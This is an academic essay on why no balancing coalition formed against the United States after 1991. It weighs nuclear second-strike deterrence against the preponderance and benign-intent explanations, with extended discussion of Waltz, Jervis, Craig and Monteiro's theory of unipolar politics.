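# Nuclear deterrence and the absence of a coalition against the United States after 1991

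## The question: why no coalition formed against the United States

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, the United States became the only country able to sustain military operations anywhere in the world. Political scientists use the term "unipole" for a state whose military power no other state matches. European history suggested that other countries might form a coalition against such a state. Habsburg Spain, France under Louis XIV and later Napoleon, and Germany twice in the twentieth century all tried to dominate the continent, and each time other powers combined to stop them.

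No coalition formed against the United States after 1991. Russia, China and, at times, France objected to American policy, but none of them built a military alliance to check it. Scholars still disagree about why. One explanation is that a state whose nuclear weapons can devastate any attacker does not need allies to survive.

### What balance-of-power theory predicts

Balance-of-power theory starts from the fact that there is no world government. Nobody is obliged to rescue a state under attack, so each state has to look after itself. T. V. Paul, a political scientist at McGill University, sets out the rest of the reasoning in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* (2005). States want to survive and stay independent, but uneven growth and new technology make some of them stronger than others. When one state threatens to dominate, the others arm themselves or join forces, because they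 expect that an unchecked power will eventually turn on them and that some of them will lose their independence.

This response is called balancing, and it takes two forms. In internal balancing, a state increases its own military strength, as the Soviet Union did when it expanded its nuclear arsenal to catch up with the American one. In external balancing, it finds allies, as the United States did when it drew close to communist China against the Soviet Union. In *Grand Strategy*, an explainer for the Washington think tank Defense Priorities, McCallion (2024) observes that alliances mattered less than armament during the Cold War because there was no third great power that could tip the balance by choosing a side.

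The wars against Napoleon are an example of external balancing, and they show how slow it can be. Between 1805 and 1807 the French army beat Austria, Prussia and Russia in turn. Coalitions formed, broke up after defeats and formed again, often with British money. Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria did not all fight on the same side until 1813. They took Paris the next year and, after Napoleon returned from exile, finally defeated him at Waterloo in 1815. These governments distrusted one another and had made separate deals with France when it suited them, but fear for their own survival eventually outweighed their distrust. Looking at the wider record, Paul cautions that threatened states have also sided with the stronger power or left the fighting to others, so a coalition never forms automatically.

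Several scholars applied this reasoning to the United States as soon as the Cold War ended. In his 1993 article *The Unipolar Illusion*, the political scientist Christopher Layne predicted that new great powers would rise in response to American dominance and that the United States would not be the only great power for long. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known balance-of-power theorist of the time, expected the same.

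### The American lead after 1991

The United States had a large lead on every usual measure. *American Primacy in Perspective* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2002) estimated that it would spend more on defence in 2003 than the next fifteen to twenty countries combined. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) compiled figures for the major powers in 2006, and the same three scholars updated them to 2009 in their book *International Relations Theory and the Consequences of Unipolarity*. The latest figures come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026), which tracks military budgets worldwide.

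| Military spending in billions of current US dollars (share of world total) | 2006 | 2009 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 529 (46%) | 663 (43%) | 954 (33%) |
| China | 50 (4%) | 99 (7%) | 336 (12%) |
| Russia | 35 (3%) | 61 (4%) | 190 (7%) |
| Britain | 59 (5%) | 69 (4%) | 89 (3%) |
| France | 53 (5%) | 67 (4%) | 68 (2%) |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because SIPRI revises its estimates over time and the Chinese and Russian figures for 2025 are estimates. Dollar totals also understate what China and Russia get for their money, since soldiers and equipment cost less there. Even so, the US lead over China has clearly narrowed, from more than ten times China's spending in 2006 to under seven times in 2009 and 2.8 times in 2025. The absence of a coalition is therefore hardest to explain in the first two decades after 1991, when the gap was widest.

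The American military lead was also cheap in those decades. Military spending took about 4 percent of national income in 2006, compared with an average of nearly 10 percent between 1950 and 1970, according to Ikenberry and colleagues. By their figures, the United States spent about seven times as much on military research and development as Germany, Japan, France and Britain combined, which made it hard for anyone to catch up in quality.

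The United States had the money to sustain military operations far from home, an ability scholars call power projection, and it had no competitor in this. In *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), Monteiro counts more than 1,000 military facilities in over 140 countries that American forces ran or could use, with more than 200,000 personnel stationed in them. (Such counts depend on what is included; Paul cites nearly 650 bases a decade earlier.) Seventeen other countries had navies able to fight on the open ocean, and the American fleet was larger than all seventeen combined. Monteiro cautions, however, that the other nuclear powers could not rival the United States around the world but might still avoid defeat in a war to defend themselves.

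### What the other powers did

Britain stayed the closest American ally throughout. France remained an ally too, though in 2002 and 2003 it joined Germany and Russia at the United Nations in opposing the invasion of Iraq. Their opposition was diplomatic, and none of the three promised to defend the others against the United States.

Russia and China went somewhat further in words, announcing a "strategic partnership", and Russia sold China weapons. Brooks and Wohlforth found no joint planning against Washington or commitment requiring sacrifice that might have risked a confrontation. The arms sales helped a Chinese military with old equipment and a Russian arms industry short of customers. In 1999 the two governments kept the UN Security Council from approving NATO's air war against Yugoslavia over Kosovo, but NATO went ahead without approval. Paul noted in 2005 that the United States had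 extended NATO into Eastern Europe and begun work on missile defences without provoking a major balancing effort.

Some scholars argued that a milder kind of balancing had begun. Pape, in *Soft Balancing against the United States* (2005), used the term "soft balancing" for attempts to delay and frustrate American policy through international institutions, economic pressure and diplomacy, and warned that military balancing could follow. Brooks and Wohlforth replied in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing* (2005) that supporters of the idea had not considered other explanations for the same behaviour. The two sides disagreed about what to call the diplomacy, but agreed that the major powers had formed no military alliance against the United States.

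The claim that nobody balanced against the United States is solid for alliances but needs more care for armament, or internal balancing. Brooks and Wohlforth found that most major powers had cut military spending relative to national income since 1995, and many had cut it outright. China soon departed from this pattern. SIPRI records that Chinese military spending rose in each of the 31 years to 2025, the longest run of any country in its database. Yet the 2025 budget took an estimated 1.7 percent of China's national income, the same as the average for 2016 to 2024. Over that decade, at least, its military spending grew about as fast as the economy, without the kind of strain that the Cold War put on both superpowers.

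In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), Layne conceded that his 1993 prediction had been wrong, as had Waltz's. He gave three reasons, none of which involves nuclear weapons. Second-rank powers had felt pressure to align with the United States as well as to oppose it. The most likely challengers (Russia, China, Germany and Japan) all had domestic problems. And states find it harder to bring down an existing dominant power than to stop one from rising. He still held to the underlying theory and thought that China's rise might yet bear it out.

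### Nuclear forces that can survive an attack

Nuclear weapons give a state little safety if an enemy can destroy them before the state can fire them. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, wrote in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it." A smaller arsenal can therefore deter an attack that a larger but more vulnerable one would not.

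A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a state after an enemy has attacked it. For example, a submarine at sea could fire its missiles after the bases at home have been destroyed. A state's ability to retaliate depends on survivability, the likelihood that enough weapons and the means to order their use will outlast a first strike. Ten bombers are much more likely to survive in the air than parked beside one runway. Survivability includes the means to give orders because intact missiles may go unused if the attack has killed the leadership or cut its communications.

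Counterforce is an attack on an opponent's nuclear forces and their command, such as a strike on a missile silo, rather than on its cities. The same warhead could be used against either kind of target. The purpose of counterforce is to disarm the opponent, or at least to reduce its retaliation to a level the attacker could bear.

Under mutual assured destruction, neither side can disarm the other, and each can devastate the other even after absorbing a first strike. The United States and the Soviet Union are the standard example. In an article for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, the political scientists Lieber and Press date the stalemate between them to the mid-1960s. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review of recent scholarship, traces a school of thought to mutual assured destruction because it leaves no route to military victory.

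States protect their weapons mainly through hardening, concealment and redundancy (Lieber and Press, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, 2017). Redundancy means owning enough weapons, of enough different kinds, that some will get through. Hardening and concealment explain why an enemy would have to attack the main types of missile force in such different ways.

A missile silo is a reinforced concrete shaft in the ground. It cannot move and satellites can photograph it, so an attacker knows where it is for decades. It relies on its strength for protection, so its safety depends on how accurately the other side can shoot. Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about 90 percent by 2017.

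Mobile launchers are protected mainly by being hard to find. A heavy truck carrying a missile has little armour, and an explosion some distance away can wreck it, but the attacker has to know where the truck is when the warhead arrives. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Better radar satellites and drones have since made such searches easier, but success is still far from certain.

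Strategists usually rank submarines as the safest part of the nuclear triad because they can hide in the ocean. But a submarine in port is an easy target, a government may struggle to communicate with one at sea, and each boat carries so many warheads that losing even one is a serious loss. Submarines can also be found at sea. Lieber and Press report that the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol during parts of the Cold War.

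### The nuclear explanation and its rivals

The nuclear explanation is that major powers did not balance against the United States because secure second-strike forces already protected their survival. An alliance would have brought them burdens and risks in return for security they already had.

Two explanations compete with nuclear deterrence. The preponderance explanation, which Wohlforth's *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) made prominent, is that other states did not balance against the United States because its lead was too large to overcome. The benign-intent explanation is that they did not balance because they did not see the United States as a threat. *Waiting for Balancing* (Lieber and Alexander, 2005) defends a version of this second explanation.

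A scholar can hold more than one of these views. Paul gives three reasons why major powers did not fear conquest. The first is nuclear weapons, and the others are American restraint towards separatist movements in Russia, China and India and a general belief that no army can permanently subdue a hostile nation. Craig (2009) argues in *American power preponderance and the nuclear revolution* that adding nuclear deterrence strengthens the preponderance explanation. The nuclear explanation is also limited, since Germany and Japan had no nuclear weapons of their own and did not balance against the United States either.

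The nuclear explanation contains two claims, and either could be false while the other is true. The first is that nuclear forces secured the survival of the states that owned them. Whether they did depends on the silos, trucks, submarines and command posts those states had, and on what American forces could have done to them at a given date. If a first strike could have disarmed Russia or China, their safety rested on something else.

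The other claim is that states would have balanced in order to survive. Paul treats the fear of losing sovereignty as a necessary condition for military balancing. Layne disagrees, arguing that states that expect no attack may still build up their forces in order to run an independent foreign policy, a practice Layne calls "leash-slipping". A government that is sure of its own survival can still have reason to check the United States, for example if it wants influence over its neighbours or possession of a disputed island.

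## How a nuclear deterrent could replace a coalition

A coalition and a nuclear arsenal can both protect a state from conquest, but they do it in different ways. Monteiro (2012), in *We Can Never Study Merely One Thing*, sets out the reasoning step by step, as the starting point for a larger theory. In outline it runs:

1. States want above all to survive, so they look for protection against any state strong enough to conquer them.
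2. Where everyone has only conventional weapons, a state needs forces roughly equal to an attacker's. A state that is too weak alone can join a coalition and add its allies' armies to its own.
3. A second-strike force offers another kind of protection. Its owner may be unable to stop an invasion, but it can threaten the invader with more damage than any conquest is worth.
4. That damage depends on how many warheads survive and reach their targets. It does not depend on which side has the larger army, navy or air force.
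5. A state with such a force can therefore tolerate a much stronger rival, and it does not need allies in order to survive.

### Why armies add up and nuclear arsenals do not

Much of this reasoning goes back to Kenneth Waltz, who in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) separated two ways of discouraging an attack that people often confuse. Defence means having forces so strong that an attacker expects to fail. France built the Maginot Line, its chain of forts along the German border, for this purpose. Deterrence means being able to punish an attacker so severely that success would not be worth having. A force built only for one of these purposes cannot serve the other.

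Allies are useful for defence because their armies can be added together. Waltz argued that nuclear forces don't combine in this way, because their strength depends on the quality of the warheads, missiles, sensors and command systems, and putting two modest arsenals together does not improve the quality of either. Governments are also unwilling to share control of nuclear weapons, since firing them could lead to their own country's destruction. Charles de Gaulle, the president who oversaw France's first nuclear tests, often said that nuclear weapons make alliances obsolete, and Waltz thought he was right about strategic nuclear forces. On this view, a nuclear state has less need of allies, and allies with small arsenals have less to offer it.

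Britain and France stayed in NATO after building nuclear weapons, which is an obvious objection to the idea that a deterrent can replace allies. Waltz replied that both still depended on the United States because they were weak in conventional arms and economically vulnerable. They also hoped that their own weapons would give them some say over when the Americans used theirs. Alliances added relatively little to the superpowers' own safety. In 1978 the Soviet Union accounted for over 90 percent of the Warsaw Pact's military spending and the United States for about 60 percent of NATO's. Waltz described NATO as, in practice, a set of American guarantees to countries that could not protect the United States in return.

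The claim that deterrence does not require equal forces rests on how much damage a few warheads can do. Waltz argued that a government that might lose one city or ten does not need a precise estimate of its losses. He later applied this argument to China in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000). He wrote that China had five to seven missiles that could hit almost any American target and a dozen or more that could reach the west coast. The missiles were immobile and vulnerable, but Waltz doubted that an American president would attack them and risk losing Seattle, San Francisco and San Diego if a few survived.

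Some strategists believe that a larger nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage. They point to crises such as Cuba in 1962 and the 1999 fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil, where they think the stronger side used its nuclear lead as leverage. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) uses declassified documents to dispute their reading of these cases. The five steps above are about conquest, and even if the strategists are right, leverage in a crisis is much less than the ability to conquer a nuclear state.

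### A worked example

Suppose an attacker values conquering a neighbour at 100 units. The neighbour has nuclear weapons, and the attacker thinks there is a 5 percent chance of retaliation, which would cause a loss of 10,000 units. The expected loss is 5 percent of 10,000, or 500 units. That is five times the value of the conquest, even though retaliation is unlikely.

If the attacker doubles its conventional strength, victory may become more certain, but even a certain victory is worth only 100, and the expected loss from retaliation is still 500. For the attack to be worthwhile, the attacker has to get the chance of retaliation below 1 percent, or the damage below 2,000. Counterforce strikes might achieve this, as might defences that can shoot down the surviving warheads. If a first strike reduced the chance of retaliation to 0.5 percent, the expected loss would be 50 and the attack would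 be worth making.

Allies matter much more in a conventional war. Suppose an attacker has an 80 percent chance of winning the same prize, worth 100, from a neighbour without nuclear weapons, and would suffer losses of 30 in the war. The attacker can expect a net gain of 50. If the neighbour finds allies who cut the chance of victory to 30 percent and raise the attacker's losses to 60, the attacker can expect a net loss of 30 and should not attack. The same allies would do little for the nuclear-armed neighbour, because an attacker could already expect a large net loss from attacking it.

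The numbers are invented, but Waltz made the same point about small risks. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, in The National Interest, reviews the book in which Waltz debated nuclear proliferation with the political scientist Scott Sagan. It quotes Waltz as writing that a "low probability of carrying a highly destructive attack home" is enough to deter. In a passage he added to the second edition, Waltz also wrote that nuclear weapons make small conventional forces equivalent to large ones, because nobody can use the large ones against a nuclear power.

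The 5 percent chance of retaliation is the hardest number to justify, and it probably depends on what is at stake. Waltz expected a state to fight harder to keep its own territory than an attacker would to annex it, so a threat to retaliate is most believable when the state's survival is in danger. In a dispute over a remote island, the chance of retaliation might be well under 1 percent, and the same arsenal would then not deter an attack.

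Governments can also raise the risk of war on purpose. The National Interest reviewer objects that wars often have no clear attacker, and that each side may keep raising the risk in the belief that the other will back down. In 1962 American leaders went ahead with a confrontation over the Soviet missiles in Cuba although Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had warned that it could lead to general war. This is a serious objection to the idea that nuclear weapons make everyone cautious all the time. It is a weaker objection to the claim that they prevent deliberate conquest, the danger that coalitions traditionally formed to meet.

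### Two reasons not to form a coalition

In the example, the attacker sees that an attack would be too dangerous, which keeps the neighbour safe. By the same reasoning, American leaders after 1991 knew they could not safely attack Russia or China. Russian and Chinese leaders knew this too, so they felt safe and had no need for a coalition against the United States.

Russian and Chinese leaders could also have weighed the risks to their own countries. Suppose that ending American dominance would have been worth 100 to Russia, and that a serious challenge had a 2 percent chance of ending in a nuclear war, which would have meant a loss of 10,000. The expected loss from a challenge would be 200, more than the 100 Russia could gain. Russia would then have left American dominance unchallenged for fear of nuclear war, however much it resented that dominance.

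Nuclear weapons produce both safety and fear, and the two are easy to confuse because no coalition forms in either case. A government that feels safe would gain little from a coalition, while a frightened one might badly want a coalition but not dare to form it.

### Waltz: safe states that would balance anyway

Waltz's argument was mainly about security. *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities* (1990) presents nuclear weapons as a way to get it at reasonable cost. About twenty years later, in the National Interest article *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, Waltz applied the idea directly to American dominance, arguing that only nuclear weapons could stop the United States from imposing its will, because no country could build a conventional defence against it. Waltz added that nuclear states could cut their arsenals without changing the military relations between them, as long as they kept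 enough weapons for a second strike.

Waltz predicted that even nuclear states would not put up with American dominance indefinitely. In *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993), he argued that the bipolar world survived in an altered form because Russia could still take care of itself. But with Russian power fading, he expected other states, "alone or in concert", to bring American power into balance.

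Waltz repeated the forecast in his 2000 article, under the heading "Balancing Power: Not Today but Tomorrow". He thought a world with one dominant power was the least durable arrangement, because dominant powers wear themselves out by taking on too many tasks abroad, and because weaker states worry about what they will do later even if they behave well now. He named the European Union (or a coalition led by Germany), China, Japan and, in the more distant future, Russia as powers that might restore a balance.

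Waltz attributed the delay in forming a coalition to the number of great powers left after the Cold War. Earlier great wars had left several, which could quickly regroup against the winner, but the end of the Cold War left only one. Although Waltz was the best-known defender of nuclear deterrence, he did not use it to explain the missing coalition. Yet in the same article he described China's few missiles as a sufficient deterrent. He went further in a footnote, saying that countries reach nuclear parity once they have second-strike forces, whatever the size or quality of their arsenals.

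Part of this tension disappears because Germany and Japan had no nuclear weapons and depended on American protection for their survival. Waltz expected Japan to doubt that protection sooner or later and build its own nuclear force. Building one would be a way of balancing, so Waltz could predict without contradiction that states lacking nuclear weapons would want them.

China is harder to fit into this argument. If it could already deter an American attack, it did not need to balance against the United States to survive. Waltz seems to have had motives other than survival in mind as well. He argued that as economies grow, their governments acquire wider interests and want the means to look after them, and that a country that could be a great power but chooses not to be one is an anomaly. Nuclear weapons would keep the resulting rivalry from turning into war, but they would not prevent the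 rivalry itself. In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Craig interprets this school of thought similarly, saying its members expect nuclear weapons to spread and balance-of-power politics to return, with rivalries like the Cold War.

On this reading Waltz does not contradict himself, but the nuclear explanation is weaker, because states that are sure of their survival still have a reason to balance, as they do in Layne's account of leash-slipping.

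### Jervis and Craig: the fear of nuclear war

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, made the fullest case that nuclear weapons had transformed world politics, above all in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). According to Craig and Amadae's (2021) review of Lieber and Press's book *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, Jervis argued that fear of a general war that could destroy everyone would lead nuclear powers to compete less intensely and settle into a stable peace. Such a war could happen even if nobody wanted it. Monteiro explains that Jervis thought any war between great powers would be very hard to keep limited, because each side would become more deeply involved and more afraid of being the second to strike.

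Jervis also used the argument from safety in a later book, *System Effects* (1997). Monteiro cites his observation that nuclear weapons make alliances less important by guaranteeing their owners' survival. In the same book he wrote that for a balance of power to emerge, "war must be a viable tool of statecraft." The coalition against Napoleon, for instance, worked because its armies could beat his and march into Paris. No group of states could do that to the United States without risking its own destruction. A coalition would therefore have been less useful as well as less necessary.

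Craig's 2009 article, mentioned earlier, brings this thinking to the preponderance explanation. The size of the American lead is not the only practical obstacle in that explanation. As Craig notes in a 2024 interview with E-International Relations, any Eurasian power that tried to catch up would also risk alarming its neighbours. Craig adds the danger of nuclear war: a rival that somehow overcame the practical obstacles would still have to face the possibility that its challenge would end in catastrophe. (John Glenn attacked the argument in *The flawed logic of a MAD man* in 2011.)

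Craig's other work emphasizes safety more. Craig and Amadae write that the United States could not turn its enormous lead into full control over its rivals because Russia and China kept their second-strike forces, which made it too dangerous to invade either country or even to coerce it seriously. In the 2024 interview, Craig says that small states can also deter American attack and coercion with a modest nuclear arsenal, which gives the United States a strong interest in stopping other countries from acquiring one.

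### From nuclear fear to world government

Brooks and Wohlforth hoped that American preponderance could last indefinitely if the United States used it generously. Craig rejects this part of their position because the danger of nuclear war would remain. He argues in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* that independent states will eventually fight a nuclear war if they keep nuclear weapons and nobody has the authority to restrain them. Deterrence would have to work forever to prevent this.

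Craig does not think disarmament agreements can solve the problem, because no government could be sure that the others were keeping them. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both backed away from plans to put atomic weapons under international control. Craig reports that the American Joint Chiefs of Staff considered even a 99 percent guarantee against Soviet cheating inadequate. In Craig's view, the only lasting solution is a world state with a monopoly on the weapons needed to wage war, though Craig admits in the interview that this looks impossible, especially at present.

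Daniel Deudney, a political theorist at Johns Hopkins University, also thinks nuclear weapons are incompatible with a world of fully independent states. But he fears that a world state could become an inescapable tyranny, and proposes arms control institutions through which states would restrain one another. Craig answers that the United States would dominate those institutions, so illiberal nuclear powers would refuse to join.

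Deudney examined American dominance in *Unipolarity and nuclear weapons* (2011), a chapter in the book on unipolarity that Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth edited. He observes that almost no analysts of nuclear weapons consider unipolarity, although almost everyone who writes about unipolarity mentions nuclear weapons. The chapter starts from the view, shared by most theorists, that nuclear weapons deter conflict by making war vastly more destructive. This view is compatible with both safety and fear, since the prospect of such a war protects weaker states from attack and also discourages them from starting conflicts. Monteiro cites the chapter to support the argument from safety, which holds that a state can now secure its survival without becoming as powerful as the strongest one.

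The Princeton political scientist John Ikenberry also accepts, in *Liberal Leviathan* (2011), that nuclear deterrence replaces the alliances that states once formed against a dominant power. But he is better known for arguing that American-led rules and institutions made American power acceptable to others, and deterrence is only a supporting part of that account.

### What safety and fear predict

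The two mechanisms lead to different expectations, most clearly when something goes wrong with a rival's deterrent.

| Situation | If rivals held back because they felt safe | If rivals held back because they were afraid |
|---|---|---|
| A rival has a secure second strike | It sees little need for allies, but may take risks in smaller disputes | It avoids confrontation with the United States, even in smaller disputes |
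| New American weapons threaten its second strike | It strengthens its arsenal and may look for allies | It may become more cautious, since a war would now be even worse for it |
| A state has no nuclear weapons | It still needs a protector, a coalition or a bomb | It may hold back too, because a nuclear war could destroy it as well |

Craig and Amadae agree with the safety explanation about what would follow a threat to a rival's deterrent. They expect China to respond to any American ability to destroy its retaliatory forces, leading to an arms race that China would rather avoid. In their account, China's nuclear restraint was a choice that depended on American restraint.

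The case for a nuclear deterrent replacing a coalition is harder to make for smaller disputes. In a 2015 roundtable with Wohlforth and others, Michael Beckley of Tufts University points out that if nuclear deterrence is as reliable as its defenders believe, it also makes conventional war safer to fight. He cites Avery Goldstein, a specialist on Chinese security policy, who found that Chinese leaders apparently held this view and were investing in forces for short conventional wars. Fear of escalation does not stop such leaders from acting, though they may still have too little reason to want a coalition.

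The Cold War fits neither mechanism well. American and Soviet leaders led rival alliances for four decades even though they had good reason to fear nuclear war. Craig and Amadae note that the two superpowers avoided direct showdowns after the Cuban missile crisis. Fear therefore seems to better explain why the superpowers did not fight each other than why states would avoid an alliance, since signing a treaty is a much smaller step than starting a war.

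Both superpowers went on improving their nuclear forces long after each could devastate the other. Lieber and Press take this as evidence that being able to strike back after a nuclear attack never made them feel secure. Craig and Amadae answer that military planners may have prepared to win a nuclear war while presidents did everything they could to avoid one. They add that governments can keep up a mistaken policy for decades, as the United States did when it refused to recognise communist China for thirty years. Some weapons may therefore have had no sound strategic purpose, but leaders in Moscow and Beijing still had to judge their own safety by what those weapons could do.

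## When nuclear-armed rivals would still balance: Monteiro's theory

Monteiro, a political scientist at Yale, gave the fullest account of when a nuclear arsenal is enough. In *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, he accepts that a second-strike force can take the place of allies. But he argues that a nuclear-armed rival can tolerate American military superiority only as long as the United States does not interfere with the rival's economy or region. Otherwise, the rival will build up its conventional forces as well.

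When Monteiro began the book in the mid-2000s, scholars were arguing about how long American dominance would last. One side pointed to China's fast growth and the other to the size of the American military lead. In the 2015 roundtable with Wohlforth and colleagues, Monteiro complained that both sides assumed a richer state eventually becomes militarily stronger. He wanted to know what makes a government turn wealth into weapons.

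### Great, major and minor powers

Monteiro defines a great power as a state that can defend itself and sustain military operations in at least one region beyond its own, on a scale similar to the strongest state's. A major power cannot sustain such operations but has "a plausible chance of avoiding defeat" if the strongest state launches an all-out attack on it. A minor power has neither ability. By these definitions, the United States has been the only great power since 1991.

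In *Unrest Assured*, an earlier article, Monteiro counted all eight of the other states with nuclear weapons as major powers: Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. This ranks North Korea above Japan, which falls into the same class as the Pacific island of Nauru. Jeffrey Taliaferro of Tufts University objected to this in the roundtable. Monteiro admitted that the line was arbitrary, but kept it because he mainly wanted to separate states that could deter an American attack from states that could not. He added that having nuclear weapons was the easiest way to identify the first group today.

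### The two conditions

A state with a second-strike force can survive without matching a stronger rival, and trying to catch up could be dangerous. Monteiro warned in 2012 that other nuclear states might see a large conventional build-up as a sign of aggressive plans and act first.

The imbalance can therefore last, but only if the unipole does two things. It must accommodate the major powers' economic growth, because nuclear weapons can deter an invasion but cannot keep foreign markets open, and a state that stops growing may eventually be unable to protect itself. It must also uphold the status quo in the major powers' regions. Monteiro defines the status quo as the existing borders, political alignments and distribution of power.

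| What the United States does | What Monteiro expects nuclear-armed rising powers to do |
|---|---|
| Accommodates their growth and upholds the order in their region | Stop at a nuclear deterrent and regional forces |
| Tries to contain their growth | Build up conventional forces against the United States |
| Tries to change the order in their region in its own favour | Build up conventional forces against the United States |
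| Withdraws from their region | Arm against one another, which also closes the gap with the United States |

Withdrawal, in the last row, would spare American soldiers but leave other states to deal with their neighbours alone. The forces they built for that purpose would gradually erode the American lead. Monteiro therefore recommends the first strategy, which he calls "defensive accommodation", even though it might allow another country to overtake the American economy.

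Another drawback of the strategy is the risk of war with minor powers. Since the Soviet collapse, a minor power at odds with the United States has had no other great power to turn to, so it has a strong reason to seek nuclear weapons. The United States then has a strong reason to attack before it gets them. Monteiro sees the 2003 invasion of Iraq this way. His theory predicts restraint among nuclear powers alongside frequent wars against weaker states. By his count, the United States was at war in 14 of the 24 years after the Cold War.

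Monteiro also thought it mattered that the United States became dominant suddenly, when its only competitor fell apart. If it had set out to dominate the world, he argued, other states would have suspected its motives, and even nuclear-armed ones would probably have balanced against it. The theory therefore depends on how rivals interpret American intentions, and some American officials soon wanted to preserve the country's dominance. Layne points out in the roundtable that a draft Pentagon plan of 1992 already proposed to deter competitors "from even aspiring to a larger regional or global role".

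### Why economic pressure could lead to an arms build-up

Monteiro later worked on the economic condition with his Yale colleague Alexandre Debs. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) models a dominant state that can take part of whatever a weaker state produces, for example through tariffs or sanctions. Because the dominant state cannot credibly promise to hold back, the weaker state expects to lose part of its gains and invests less than it otherwise would, which leaves the two countries together poorer.

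In the model, peace lasts as long as this lost output is worth less than the combined cost of a war. Suppose interference would destroy 50 units of future output and a war would cost the two sides a total of 30. War is then unavoidable, even though the weaker state would probably lose it. If the war could turn nuclear and cost 10,000, the same interference would not be worth fighting over.

The weaker state would still have a reason to arm, because a militarily stronger state can demand better terms and so a larger share of the output. This could plausibly explain how Monteiro's first condition works. A government under economic pressure would build up its forces to improve its bargaining position, without intending to fight. However, the example used to illustrate the model is the Second World War, when Germany and Japan had no nuclear weapons. It is less clear that more ships and aircraft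 would win one nuclear power better trading terms from another.

In the model, two things also protect a weaker state, and both mattered for China. International trade rules make it harder for the dominant state to single out one country, and a large economic sphere of influence leaves the weaker state less exposed.

### Is survival what states want most?

Layne made three main objections in the roundtable, and Beckley added a fourth about China's aims. Layne's first objection was that survival is only a means to other ends. He quotes Waltz's remark that states can safely seek "tranquility, profit, and power" only once their survival is assured. Before 1914, Germany built a large battle fleet that it did not need to survive, partly because it wanted Britain to treat it as an equal. The resulting naval race helped bring on the First World War.

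Monteiro replied that the German case came from a time when competing for status did not carry a risk of nuclear war. He also pointed out that he shared his assumption about survival with Waltz and with John Mearsheimer, who expects the United States and China to become rivals. The assumption therefore could not explain why Monteiro's conclusions were more hopeful. He added that if he had assumed that states grow more ambitious as they grow richer, conflict would have followed from that assumption alone.

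The point about 1914 is fair, but the rest of the reply is weaker than it looks. Without nuclear weapons, no state is fully safe, so a state that wants only to survive and one that wants influence will both arm against a stronger neighbour, and a theorist can assume either motive and reach much the same prediction. Once nuclear weapons make a state safe, whether it balances depends on its other aims, so Monteiro's assumption about motives matters far more to his theory's predictions than it does to Waltz's.

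### The Soviet Union from 1945 to 1949

Layne's historical evidence came from the years just after the Second World War, which he calls the United States' first unipolar moment. The United States then had half the world's industrial output and was the only country with the atomic bomb, yet the Soviet Union competed hard against it. Layne argued that if nuclear weapons make balancing pointless, Moscow should have given up.

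This is Monteiro's most successful reply. His theory predicts that a state without a nuclear deterrent will balance as hard as it can, and the Soviet Union, which had no atomic bomb until 1949, did. Monteiro also disputes that the period was unipolar. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home, and an American military committee concluded in May 1949 that even an atomic attack would not seriously impair the Soviet army's ability to advance into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East.

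Layne had a better example, which Monteiro did not answer. Both superpowers kept up an intense conventional competition after the Soviet Union had reached nuclear parity and each could destroy the other. The later Cold War is the longest record of two states with secure arsenals, and neither acted as though its arsenal was enough on its own. Monteiro could have replied that his theory concerns a world with one great power and that neither superpower accepted the status quo in the other's region. But his claim that a second-strike force removes the need to match a rival's army ought to apply with two great powers as well.

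### Should American strategy make any difference?

Layne's third objection was that if the danger of nuclear war stops China from challenging a restrained United States, it should also stop China from challenging an aggressive one, because the war would be just as terrible. "Either the nuclear revolution works, or it does not," Layne wrote. A state under economic pressure would do better to wait, since containment works slowly and could easily fail, while a military confrontation could bring disaster within hours.

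Monteiro answered that survival was the goal throughout. A rival that is secure and free to grow has no need to balance. If the United States tries to hold back the rival's economy, the rival's long-term survival is in doubt, and it should start arming at once rather than let its position decline. Monteiro also accused Layne of inconsistency, because Layne had argued for two decades that rising powers always balance.

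The accusation is misplaced because Layne was working out what followed from Monteiro's premises without accepting them. The answer to the main question depends on whether nuclear states refrain from balancing because they feel safe or because they are afraid. Layne is right if the reason is fear, because a nuclear war would be equally destructive whatever led to it. But a state's sense of safety could depend on which strategy the United States follows, since an arsenal that protects a country from invasion does not protect it from an embargo. Monteiro uses both arguments in the book, and Layne's objection defeats only the one based on fear.

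Even then, the reply works better for the economic condition than for the regional one. If a second-strike force protects a state from conquest, a new American ally next door does not threaten that state's survival unless American forces based there could help destroy its arsenal or block its retaliation. Otherwise the state has lost influence, which is serious, but wanting to avoid that loss is among the motives Monteiro set aside. He says his theory explains Russia's opposition to NATO enlargement, and it does so much more easily if Russia cared about influence as well as survival.

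### Does China want more than survival?

Beckley, who in other work is optimistic about how long the American lead will last, argued that China would not be content with safety and growth because its leaders wanted to change the status of Taiwan, enforce disputed territorial claims and weaken the American alliances along its coast. He was not reassured that Chinese military spending had stayed at about 2 percent of national income, since rapid economic growth had still raised the budget by 170 percent in ten years. The United States spent only 1 percent of its income on defence in the late nineteenth century, when it drove the European powers out of the Western Hemisphere.

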